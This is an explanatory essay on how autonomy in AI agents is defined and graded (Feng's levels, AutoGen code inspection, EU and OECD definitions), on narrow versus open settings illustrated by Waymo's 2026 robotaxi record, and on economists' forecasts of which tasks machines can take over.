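The middle levels are easy to confuse. At L2 the user can edit the agent's work directly, but at L3 she may have to message it to request changes. An L3 agent might ask her what she wants from the final report, while an L4 agent picks a format, such as a casual document with bullet points, and asks her to confirm it. At L5 she can read the activity logs and shut everything down, but she can't redirect the work.

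The level names can also be confusing, because another scale uses some of the same names for different roles. OpenAI's Operator, as released in early 2025, is an L2 agent on Feng's scale, so its user is a collaborator. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's five levels with an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role instead of the user's. On the older scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. Feng's scale gives the user those two roles in the reverse order. Calling a product "consultant-level" is therefore ambiguous unless the description specifies whether the AI or the user is the consultant.

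The numbers also don't carry over from one scale to another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) treats Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grade A.3, where a system does most tasks but needs input on critical decisions, as equivalent to L2 on the five-level scale. L3 looks like the closer match, since the agent there does most of the work and consults its user. Kevin Feng co-wrote both the index and the five-level scale, so the correspondence can't be obvious even to the people who know the scale best.

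A less obvious problem is that Feng and colleagues count whoever makes the initial request as the user, whether human or AI. Suppose a coding agent hands part of a job to a second agent, which checks with the first before every step. The second agent has low autonomy on this scale, even though no human sees its work. To judge whether a system is running unsupervised, one has to trace the requests back to the nearest person.

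### Autonomy as a design choice

The research agent has the same model and tools at all five levels, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. They accept that capability influences autonomy but argue that it doesn't determine it.

An agent connected to the shop owner's mailbox, bank account and supplier contracts has high agency but low autonomy if the harness holds every action until she clicks "approve". If she stops requiring approval for one tool, the agent's autonomy rises, even though its model and set of tools haven't changed.

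The owner's approval is a limited safeguard, because an email to a supplier can't be recalled even if she approved it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on designing agents for regulated industries, treats approval as a matter of autonomy and reversibility as a matter of agency. Developers determine whether an action needs approval by how they arrange the work, but whether it can be undone depends on the action itself.

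Some organisations may want to grade how much autonomy they allow a system, rather than how much it is technically capable of. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes an "Allowed Autonomy Level" for this. It predicts that most real applications will stay within the lowest three of its five levels.

Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from capability less clearly when they turn to measurement. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent attempts a set of tasks with a user available to help. The tester first sets a success threshold, T. An agent that reaches T with no help is graded L5. If it falls short, the user answers its requests for approval, as at L4, then gives advice, as at L3, and so on down the levels. The agent's grade is the level at which it reaches T.

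This is a sensible test, but it measures how much autonomy an agent can handle rather than how much it has. A weak agent that acts without consulting anyone would get a low grade, even though nobody was restraining it. Raising T from 80% to 95% could also move an agent down a level without any change to its design. An owner deciding what to delegate may find the result more useful than a grade for the design, as long as she doesn't confuse the two.

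The levels are also a rough guide to danger. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) applies the five levels to companies' agents and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones. This is a reasonable default, but Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that can earn money for itself after a simple approval from its user is about as risky as an L5 agent that can do so without approval.

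### Reading the code

Assisted evaluations are expensive, and running an agent to test it can itself do harm. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried grading agents without running them, by reading the orchestration code, which is roughly what the harness contains. They scored applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents, on five attributes. Two concern impact, meaning the consequences of what the system can do, and three concern oversight, meaning how people monitor and direct it.

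| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Running any code |
| Impact: environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A container that shields the host machine | Open access to the internet and the host machine |
| Oversight: orchestration | A fixed sequence | A flexible sequence with a limit on rounds | No limit |
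| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user only about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of a system's grade depends on a few settings. In AutoGen, for example, each agent has a "human_input_mode" parameter that can be "always", "terminate" or "never", which correspond to the three grades for keeping a human in the loop. An application that mixes these settings gets the middle grade.

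Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight received the highest grade for actions, seven for environment, and seven for running without consulting a user. None received the highest grade for observability, because all ten kept at least some record of what their agents did. Most developers had kept AutoGen's default oversight settings, which suggests that whoever chooses the defaults has considerable influence over how autonomous other people's agents will be. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container.

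The researchers agreed with one another reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration but only 0.30 for actions, which is a serious weakness because what an agent can do is half of its impact score. Developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks, and AutoGen's settings don't show these.

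Inspecting code also can't capture behaviour that emerges only when an agent meets a complicated environment, or how the agent's actions change that environment over time. An inspector may find a human in the loop because one agent chats with the user, even though several others work out of sight. Cihon and colleagues could not settle whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They suspected that the answer depends on which actions need approval.

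*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* objects more broadly that code leaves out how users and agents interact. Anthropic's data on Claude Code support this. The product has the same default for everyone, requiring the user to approve each action, but people use it differently as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching for problems.

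### What autonomy means in law

Legal definitions use autonomy to help decide whether a system counts as AI, rather than to grade it. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system is one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The Act's preamble explains autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat this as a minimum that excludes only systems people operate entirely by hand. A program that produces a recommendation after someone types in data meets this minimum, because nobody specified the recommendation.

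A spam filter and an agent that runs a company's purchasing are both autonomous enough to meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. The definition does not distinguish between their levels of autonomy because its purpose is to determine which systems the Act covers. The European Commission tells providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they plan human oversight, but the explanation of autonomy in its guidelines includes no scale for measuring it.

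The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a nearly identical definition of an AI system. Its *What is AI?* describes autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement" after people have delegated a process to it. This phrase combines independence from people with something close to Russell and Norvig's sense of autonomy. EU law separates the two by calling learning after deployment "adaptiveness" and not requiring it for a system to count as AI.

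The OECD refers to a "degree" of autonomy but doesn't provide a scale for it either. It wanted a definition that covers systems ranging from simple to complex, and it expects people who apply the definition in a particular context to add their own criteria.

In 2023 the OECD also dropped the words "operate with varying levels", in case readers thought they meant that a single system's autonomy changes over time. The OECD meant only that some systems are more autonomous than others. The EU kept the older phrase. The reading the OECD wanted to rule out now fits many agents fairly well. For example, a user can change Claude Code's autonomy in the middle of a job.

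### One agent, graded by each method

The shop's refund agent shows how much the grading methods differ. In this example, it pays valid claims of up to $100 without asking and passes any claim outside the written policy to the owner. It has three ready-made tools, runs in a container, stops after 20 turns and logs everything. Both the shop and the grades below are illustrative.

| Method | Grade | Deciding fact |
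|---|---|---|
| Independence from the designer (Russell and Norvig) | Low | It checks each order, but follows the owner's policy and learns nothing from one claim to the next |
| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | L4 | The owner hears only about exceptions |
| Code inspection (Cihon and colleagues) | Middle on all five attributes | Ready-made tools, a container, a turn limit, mixed consultation, logs |
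| EU AI Act | Meets the condition | It decides claims without a person specifying each decision |
| OECD | Some autonomy, with no grade | It acts without a person after the owner delegates the job |

The code inspection makes the agent look safer than it is. The agent gets a middling grade for environment because it runs in a container, which protects the host computer, but the refunds it issues still come out of the shop's bank account.

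Russell and Norvig's test can reveal a danger that the other methods miss, which is that an agent may keep repeating a mistake. Suppose a customer discovers that the agent never asks for a photograph of the damage and tells his friends, who start filing false claims. A human clerk would probably get suspicious by the tenth claim for a broken lamp from the same street. The agent considers each claim separately, so it may keep paying unless somebody changes its instructions or gives it a record of past claims.

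### Mistaking running time for autonomy

The time an agent works before it stops is easy to measure, and Anthropic uses it as an "imperfect proxy for autonomy". A more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and so may an agent that splits a job among several copies. Running time increases when users attempt more ambitious projects. Anthropic also sells a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times faster. This would cut a job consisting of 40 minutes of text generation to 16 minutes, with no more involvement from the user.

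Ranking agents by running time can even put them in the wrong order of autonomy. The refund agent, at L4, might settle a claim in ten seconds with nobody watching. An L2 research agent might read reports for an hour while its user works beside it and can take over at any time.

### Giving one grade to a system with several permissions

The other common mistake is to give a whole product a single level. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues graded 30 widely used agents on the five-level scale, using public documents without testing the agents, and found that most covered more than one level. ChatGPT Agent ranged from L2 to L4 and needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as completing an online purchase. Ordinary questions and answers in the same chat window were L1, so users might not realise which requests would trigger real actions.

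Developers require human approval at different points. Some programming agents required confirmation before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents required it only for high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. An average over all of an agent's actions would hide these differences. If the refund agent looks up 500 orders, pays 40 refunds and writes one email to a supplier, the email barely affects the average, but it may be the only action the owner can't reverse. She would do better to list the actions and note who approves each one and whether anyone can undo it.

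Permissions can also change between setup and use. HubSpot Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for their own workflows, was at L1 to L3 while a user designed an agent and at L5 once the agent was running. Approval was required by default during creation, but agents triggered by a change in the data could work in the background without it. A manager who tried an agent during setup would have seen it request approval before acting and could easily have assumed that it always would.

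## Telling a narrow setting from an open one

An agent that works well alone at one job may fail at another with the same permissions because the settings differ. "Narrow" and "open" roughly describe the difference, but each word covers several features that needn't occur together. Chess has simple rules, but it also has an opponent who is trying to win. A warehouse forklift has no opponent, but if it drops a box of wine glasses, the damage can't be undone. It is therefore easier to judge a setting one feature at a time.

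### Six features to check

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig classify environments by seven properties. An environment is fully observable if the agent's sensors give it everything relevant to its choice. It contains one agent or several. It is deterministic if the present state and the agent's action determine what happens next. It is episodic if each decision stands alone, as when a robot inspects one part after another, and sequential if a choice affects later ones. It is static if it stays the same while the agent decides, and dynamic if it can change. It is discrete if it has distinct states, like the positions on a chessboard, and continuous if it varies smoothly, like the angle of a steering wheel. An environment is known if the agent or its designer knows its rules. A solitaire player knows the rules but can't see the face-down cards, while someone trying an unfamiliar video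 game sees the whole screen but doesn't know what the buttons do. Taxi driving is the harder case on every property except the last, since a driver generally knows how cars and traffic behave.

These are mostly yes-or-no properties. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) offers a finer scale, grading AI systems from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions, two of which describe the setting. Environmental diversity depends on how many types of element the setting contains (objects, people and other agents, physical conditions, rules) and how much they interact. Level 2 means a few types, usually fewer than five, with few interactions. Level 4 means many types and many interactions, and level 5 means there is no limit on either. Environmental dynamism depends on how often, how fast and how much the setting changes. The level is 1 if all three are low, 4 if one is high, and 5 if two are high.

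Porter and colleagues judge how diverse a setting is by counting only what the system can perceive, which is an odd choice. By their measure, a car whose cameras miss a traffic officer is working in a less diverse setting than a car whose cameras detect him, even though he is standing in the road in both cases. Anyone deciding whether to leave a system unsupervised should judge how varied the setting is from their own knowledge of the job, and ask separately how much of that variety the system can observe.

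Neither scheme directly covers how soon errors show or whether anyone can undo them. Russell and Norvig come close in a later chapter, where they call a space "safely explorable" if the agent can still reach a goal from every state it can get into, which rules out a maze with a pit.

The table scores the invented shop's two jobs on all six features, with rough INSYTE levels for the first two.

| Feature | What to check | Refund claims | Supplier disputes |
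|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of situations | Whether new kinds of case keep turning up | Narrow: a claim fits the written policy or goes to the owner (level 2) | Open: late ships, cracked lids and contract terms, in any combination (level 4) |
| Rate of change | Whether the facts can change between looking and acting | Narrow: the order record stays the same while the agent reads it (level 1) | Mixed: days pass between emails, but one email can change everything (level 4) |
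| Observability | Whether the agent can get at the facts that decide the case | Mixed: it sees the order but not the lamp | Open: it can't see the supplier's costs or the owner's unstated priorities |
| Reactions of others | Whether anybody gains by learning how the agent behaves | Mixed: most customers don't try, but a few will | Open: the supplier adjusts to every message |
| Delay before errors show | Who would notice a mistake, and when | Mixed: a customer wrongly refused complains, but one wrongly paid keeps quiet | Open: a poor deal may come to light next year or never |
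| Undoing actions | What it costs to reverse the worst likely mistake | Narrow: the shop can reverse a payment of up to $100 | Open: the supplier can hold the shop to a written promise |

The owner can estimate the first feature from past cases. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a formula, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. The chance is roughly the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of cases so far. If 300 past refund claims include six kinds that appeared only once, the next claim has about a 2% chance of being a new kind. For 40 supplier disputes with 18 such kinds, the chance is about 45%. The formula assumes that future cases come from the same mix as past ones, so it stops working when customers learn what the agent will pay for and change their claims.

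A setting can be very open on one feature and still be safe because of the others. A coding agent working in a test copy of some software faces a huge variety of situations, but tests catch many of its mistakes within seconds, and the user can restore yesterday's files. The refund job is far less varied, but a fraudulent claim could go unnoticed for months.

### Treating the record as complete

Much ordinary software is narrow in another way, because it depends on the closed-world assumption, which the logician Raymond Reiter named in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978). Under this assumption, a system treats any basic fact it can't derive from its records as false. If the order database contains no return for the lamp, the system treats the lamp as not returned.

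The closed-world assumption greatly reduces the number of facts that must be stored. A shop with 10,000 customers and 500 products has five million possible customer-product pairings, but it stores only the purchases that happened and lets the software infer that the rest didn't. Under the open-world assumption, anything missing from the records is unknown, so the shop couldn't conclude from a missing record that someone had not bought a lamp.

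The closed-world assumption is safest where recording something makes it true. A seat on a flight is free, more or less by definition, if the airline's system shows no booking for it. The assumption is riskier where the record only reports events elsewhere. A courier may leave a parcel by the back door without scanning it, and anyone relying on the database would then wrongly conclude that it never arrived.

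Treating whatever the software can't derive as false can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the shop records that the kettle lids cracked either in the factory or in transit. The software can't derive either possibility, so it takes both to be false, which contradicts the record. Databases that hold only plain facts, with no "either-or" entries, avoid this problem, but business correspondence is full of such uncertainty.

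A language model doesn't have to reason this way, since it can simply report that it found no record. But an owner can easily build in the assumption without noticing. If she tells her agent to reject any claim that the shop approved the packaging unless an email proves it, the agent will contradict a supplier who got her approval over the phone. The agent can make the same mistake if the email exists but never entered its context window.

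### Making a setting narrower

People can change a setting to suit a machine. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor describes "environmental control", in which engineers simplify the surroundings until a fairly inflexible machine can work in them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls a similar process "enveloping" in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014). In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. To automate dishwashing, manufacturers built a sealed box around a few spraying arms rather than a humanoid robot to wash plates at the sink, and people learned to load the box properly.

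Autor's main example is the warehouse system made by Kiva, a robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012. Workers used to walk along the aisles looking for goods. In a Kiva warehouse, the shelves stand on a flat floor marked with codes that the robots read to find their position. A robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the item. The robot never has to recognise a toothbrush, because the software has a record of where every toothbrush is. The system relies on the closed-world assumption, which holds as long as nobody puts an item in the wrong bin.

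Kiva's robots left people to handle assorted objects. In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, which the company said could handle about three quarters of the kinds of items it stores, though Vulcan still works inside a building designed for robots.

The shop owner could envelop some of her supplier disputes too. If her next contract deducts 2% of the price for each day a shipment is late, the agent only has to count days. She would lose some flexibility, though, which she might want when a storm delays a good supplier. Floridi similarly warns that, on a larger scale, people could end up adapting to the technology that was supposed to adapt to them.

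### What the driving levels measure

Economists once cited driving as an example of work that would be hard to automate, so driverless taxis are the best available test of how narrow a setting a machine needs to operate without human direction.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation on six levels.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
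| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives itself under set conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself under set conditions, and gets itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong | Nothing |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

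A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. It may specify an area, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. The only difference between levels 4 and 5 of driving automation is that level 4 is limited to such a domain. A shuttle that drives slowly around one car park in dry weather and a taxi that crosses San Francisco at night can both be level 4, so the level gives little idea of how open the setting is. Even a level 5 car is not expected to drive in conditions that an ordinary driver couldn't manage, such as a whiteout.

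Porter and colleagues also criticize such scales because car makers use labels like "Level 2+" to get around uncertainty over where level 3 begins. They add that a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, while a level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not.

A level 4 car may be called driverless and still have people helping it from a distance. SAE distinguishes remote driving, in which a person operates the car, from remote assistance, in which a person only gives it information or advice. Waymo's 2024 blog post *Fleet response* describes an arrangement that fits SAE's definition of remote assistance. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a member of staff, who might tell it that a lane is closed or propose a path around an obstacle. The car remains in control and does not have to follow the suggestion.

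### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's robotaxi service had 13 operating areas in November 2026 by the company's own count, though some reporters count more. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) repeats Bloomberg estimates of over 1,200 cars and 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, over 900 square kilometres in Phoenix, and 155 square kilometres and a few dozen cars in Denver. The figures for 12 areas add up to at least 3,850 square kilometres, or about 0.05% of the land in the contiguous United States, though far more than 0.05% of Americans live there. In late October the company announced about 650 more square kilometres in five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

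California's regulator publishes the most detailed operating data. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports these figures for the third quarter of 2026:

| Measure in California | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Driverless rides | 4.08 million, of which 1,528,823 in September |
| Miles driven | 33.3 million, 47.9% of them with no passenger |
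| Remote assistance stops | 161,824, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles |
| Collisions, including minor contact | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |

On average, then, a car needed remote help about once every 200 miles, or four times in every hundred rides.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The company adjusts the human figures for where in each city its cars drive, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

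Those figures come from Waymo and cover only its five longest-established areas, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller advantage for the cars. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's newer data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results are compatible because they cover different years and most police-reportable crashes injure nobody.

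Crash rates also leave out harm caused without a collision. For example, a car that stops in front of a fire engine may do serious harm. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis disrupting emergency responses.

Waymo's worst problems of 2026 were on freeways, where it offered rides in only five of its service areas. It stopped freeway service for more than two months over the summer, then brought it back gradually. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market.

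*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated its software on November 6 to reduce the problem, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed off with cones. The company then issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

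### An open setting, or a bounded one

In 2014 Autor considered whether such cars could handle an open setting, and argued that Google's self-driving car, the forerunner of Waymo's, was a case of environmental control. The car compared its sensor data with detailed maps that people had prepared by hand. It could brake for a pedestrian, but its human driver had to take over when the road didn't match the map. Autor's examples were an unexpected detour and a crossing guard standing in for a traffic light. Waymo's two recalls, twelve years later, concern almost the same situations.

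Self-driving cars have changed since 2014, when they still had someone in the driver's seat, and they now usually drive with nobody there. Eleven cars in closed lanes is alarming, but the fleet drives millions of miles a week in California alone, and it would have caused far more trouble if it couldn't handle any unexpected detours.

The maps and boundaries remove some of the difficulty. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the safety data come only from urban roads mapped in advance, so the cars never had to work out an unfamiliar mountain track. But a boundary on a map does little to limit what a car meets inside it. Children run into mapped streets too, and cyclists and other drivers react to what the car does. On the checklist, Waymo has narrowed the geography but left most of the behaviour on the road open. This is strong evidence that machines can work alone even when some features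 of the setting are open.

Freeways show why the features need separate scores. They have no crossings and hardly any pedestrians, so their diversity should be lower than a city street's. However, a car that can't handle a situation on a quiet street can often stop and wait for remote staff, whereas stopping in a freeway lane can cause a crash. A row of cones is therefore probably more dangerous on a freeway, where the car also has less time to react.

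Some people expect the distinction between a bounded setting and an open one to fade as the boundaries widen. It may fade for a passenger, who has no reason to care whether her self-driving taxi is level 4 or level 5 if the service covers everywhere she wants to go.

The distinction is harder to get rid of where conditions change inside the boundary. Software can easily keep a car within a mapped area because it can track the car's position, but the car has to detect a lane closure for itself. The same stretch of freeway can be ordinary at noon and full of workers at midnight. Enlarging the map doesn't help with this and may bring in more such cases. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the cars as continually meeting situations that "they have no script to handle".

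Much depends on whether the system adapts itself or its engineers change it. Porter and colleagues have a separate scale for adaptiveness. At level 4, a system handles several kinds of change that its designers foresaw. At level 5, it must also react to many kinds they didn't foresee, and become more resilient over time. Waymo responded to the cones by having its engineers change the software for the whole fleet. A successful fix reaches every car, which is a great advantage over teaching human drivers. But the engineers usually have to learn of the problem first, and their first fix for the cones wasn't enough.

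The rate of remote assistance is a rough measure of how much Waymo's cars still depend on people. It was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, while the miles driven rose 18%. Better software may have offset harder driving, or neither may have changed much, and two quarters are too few to tell. At that rate, ten times as much driving would need ten times as much help, or about 17,600 stops a day in California. A falling rate as Waymo moved into new cities would be good evidence that the cars were coping better with unfamiliar situations, provided the company hadn't set them to ask for help less often.

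## Deciding which tasks a machine can take over

A narrow setting makes a machine's work easier, but the machine may still be unable to do a particular task there, or may cost more than a person. Economists have four tests for whether a machine can take over a task, which a user could apply in order. Could somebody write the task down as rules? If not, could a machine learn it from examples? Would the machine be cheaper than a person? Where would the training data come from? Each test led to predictions, many of which are now old enough to check.

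### Whether somebody can write down the rules

For decades, programmers had to specify in advance what a computer should do in every situation. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) based a theory of work on this limit. They call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, regardless of how dull or frequent the task is. Millions of people drive through city traffic every day, but city driving was nonroutine by this definition because nobody could write the rules for it.

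An early example of a machine doing routine work is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following instructions punched into cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a silk portrait of the inventor. The computers of 2003 were much faster, but they also mostly carried out stored instructions.

Autor and colleagues also separated manual tasks from tasks that involve information, which gave them four groups.

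| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Prediction: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Prediction: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Picking, sorting, repetitive assembly. Prediction: computers replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving. Prediction: little effect either way |

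They explain the right-hand column by quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Economists now call this Polanyi's paradox. Most adults can read the handwriting on a cheque, but they can't say how they recognise a badly written 7, so they can't explain it to a programmer. Polanyi's own examples included driving, which nobody can learn just by studying the theory of the motorcar.

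The theory predicted that as computers got cheaper, people would do less routine work and more nonroutine work with information. American data from 1960 to 1998 fit this well. Autor and colleagues scored jobs on each kind of task, with the 1960 average set at 50. By 1998 the average had risen to 62 for nonroutine work with other people and 59 for nonroutine analysis, and had fallen to 44 for routine work with information. The shifts were small in the 1960s, before most firms had computers, and were later concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

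The theory was less reliable for predicting what computers would do next. *The New Division of Labor* (Levy and Murnane, 2004) begins with a failed forecast from 1964, when a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that computers would soon cause mass unemployment. A computer could already play chess well, so it was easy to assume that simple tasks would follow, such as crossing a crowded room to pick an apple from a bowl. Forty years later, nobody had solved that problem, but computers had taken over filing, bookkeeping and mortgage underwriting.

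Levy and Murnane were more careful than the committee, but they made the opposite mistake and underestimated what machines could do. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) quotes their passage on turning left against oncoming traffic. They doubted that anyone could work out the rules a driver follows, because the turn depends on so many things at once. Six years after their book came out, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

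Taken literally, the passage has held up rather well, since engineers got cars to turn left without discovering a complete set of rules for it. The mistake was to assume that a machine needed a complete set of rules to make the turn.

The 2003 grid was also too optimistic in places. It lists picking and sorting as routine, but a label like "picking" covers jobs of very different difficulty. "Routine" is fair for identical parts on a conveyor belt, but not for the assorted goods in Kiva's warehouses, which people still had to pick by hand.

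The test is still worth applying first, since ordinary software is cheap and does the same thing every time. In the invented shop, a few lines of code can check the 30-day limit and the $100 cap on refunds, and a programmer can read them to make sure they are right. But the fact that nobody can write the rules for a task is no longer a good reason to think a machine can't do it.

### Whether a machine can learn from examples

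Machine learning uses examples in place of written rules. To build a program that reads handwritten digits without describing the shape of each digit, engineers can collect thousands of images and have people label each with the right digit. They start with a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and at first its guesses are no better than chance. After each batch of images, software measures how wrong the guesses were and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the program reads most digits correctly, including those in images the engineers held back for testing.

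Frey and Osborne explain in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* that, to automate driving, developers collected data on what drivers did in city traffic and used it to predict what a human would do in a given situation. Language models learn in much the same way, except that they predict the next piece of text. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything at this stage.

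Examples also give developers a way to measure success. Frey and Osborne point out that developers need samples of different handwriting styles to tell whether a program can handle them. Google could test its translation software on United Nations documents, which human experts translate into six languages, by scoring how closely the software's output matched the experts' translations.

This method works around Polanyi's paradox without solving it. People still can't state the rules they use, and they generally can't read them from the finished program's millions or billions of parameters. The shop owner can inspect the line of code that enforces her 30-day limit, but there is no such line for her to inspect if her agent accepts one customer's story about a broken lamp and rejects another's.

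In 2014, Autor described machine learning as a way to infer the rules that people "tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand". He still thought the obstacles to automating work that needs adaptability, common sense and creativity "remain immense". That was reasonable at the time, but it didn't indicate which obstacles would be overcome first.

### The forecast that 47% of jobs were at risk

Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that engineers could already automate almost any task, given enough data, except those in three areas they called bottlenecks.

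One obstacle to automation was perception and manipulation. Robots were bad at identifying objects in clutter, handling irregular ones and recovering after they dropped something, so a private home was much harder for them than a warehouse. Another was creative intelligence. Programs could easily produce new ideas, but nobody could define what makes a new idea valuable precisely enough to put the definition into code. The last was social intelligence, which negotiation, persuasion and care require. Chat programs kept failing to pass as human, largely because they lacked common knowledge that people find hard to put into words.

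To forecast which occupations machines could take over, Frey and Osborne met with machine-learning researchers and labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not, choosing those they were most confident about. They described each occupation with nine scores from the O*NET database, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. They trained a statistical model on the 70 and applied it to 702 occupations. Occupations with an estimated probability of automation above 0.7 accounted for 47% of American employment, and Frey and Osborne called these jobs potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

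They checked the model by hiding half of the labels and predicting them from the rest. The model scored nearly 0.9 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but the pattern could have been wrong. If the experts shared a mistaken belief about what computers could do, the model would have extended it to the other 632 occupations.

Frey and Osborne's 47% figure came from estimating what machines might become able to do. It became famous as a forecast of job losses, which they had expressly said they were not making. The number of people with jobs would also depend on prices, regulation and new kinds of work. Their estimate, made in 2013, looked two decades ahead, so the period it covers ends in 2033.

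Later evidence gives the 47% estimate limited support. The OECD reports a later estimate that put only 14% of jobs at high risk on average across countries, and 10% in the United States. Because a change of method can lower the figure from 47% to 10%, it is not much use for planning. The ranking of jobs by risk has more support than the totals. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* finds that employment after 2012 grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones. Automation may explain part of that gap, but other factors could also have slowed growth in the high-risk occupations. Total employment rose in every country studied, and it rose more in the countries that had faced higher risk.

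Some of the bottlenecks have held up better than others. Frey and Osborne predicted that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving, but not persuasion. Their 2013 model put journalists, scientists and software engineers at low risk, although in the text of the paper they wrote, more shrewdly, that software engineers' work "may soon largely be computerisable". When they returned to the subject in 2023, language models were writing code and essays, and Walmart was using AI to negotiate prices with some of its vendors. Creative and social work had turned out to include a great deal of writing, which the new models had been trained on.

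In their 2023 paper, they suspected that language models were already close to their limit, partly because developers might run out of data. This was wrong, and coding agents can now work for days. They also observed that driverless vehicles were confined to fairly structured places such as harbours and mines. This is no longer true, since Waymo now runs driverless taxis in cities.

Predictions about how firms would use AI have lasted better. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* summarises Frey and Osborne's view that firms would mostly keep a human in the loop, and would use AI less where mistakes are costly or irreversible. This agrees with the 2025 survey of deployed agents, which found that most ran only briefly before a person intervened. However, these predictions depend on what firms permit, which can change much faster than engineers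 can build a robot hand.

### Scoring tasks by their exposure

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers began to score tasks by their "exposure" to language models. In the best-known version, from 2023, Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and her colleagues counted a task as exposed if a model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it equally well.

According to The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn’t Coming for Everyone’s Job After All*, the study found that generative AI could automate some tasks in about 80% of jobs and at least half the workload in around 20%. White-collar professionals were the most exposed. This almost reverses the 2003 grid, in which computers replaced clerks and helped professionals.

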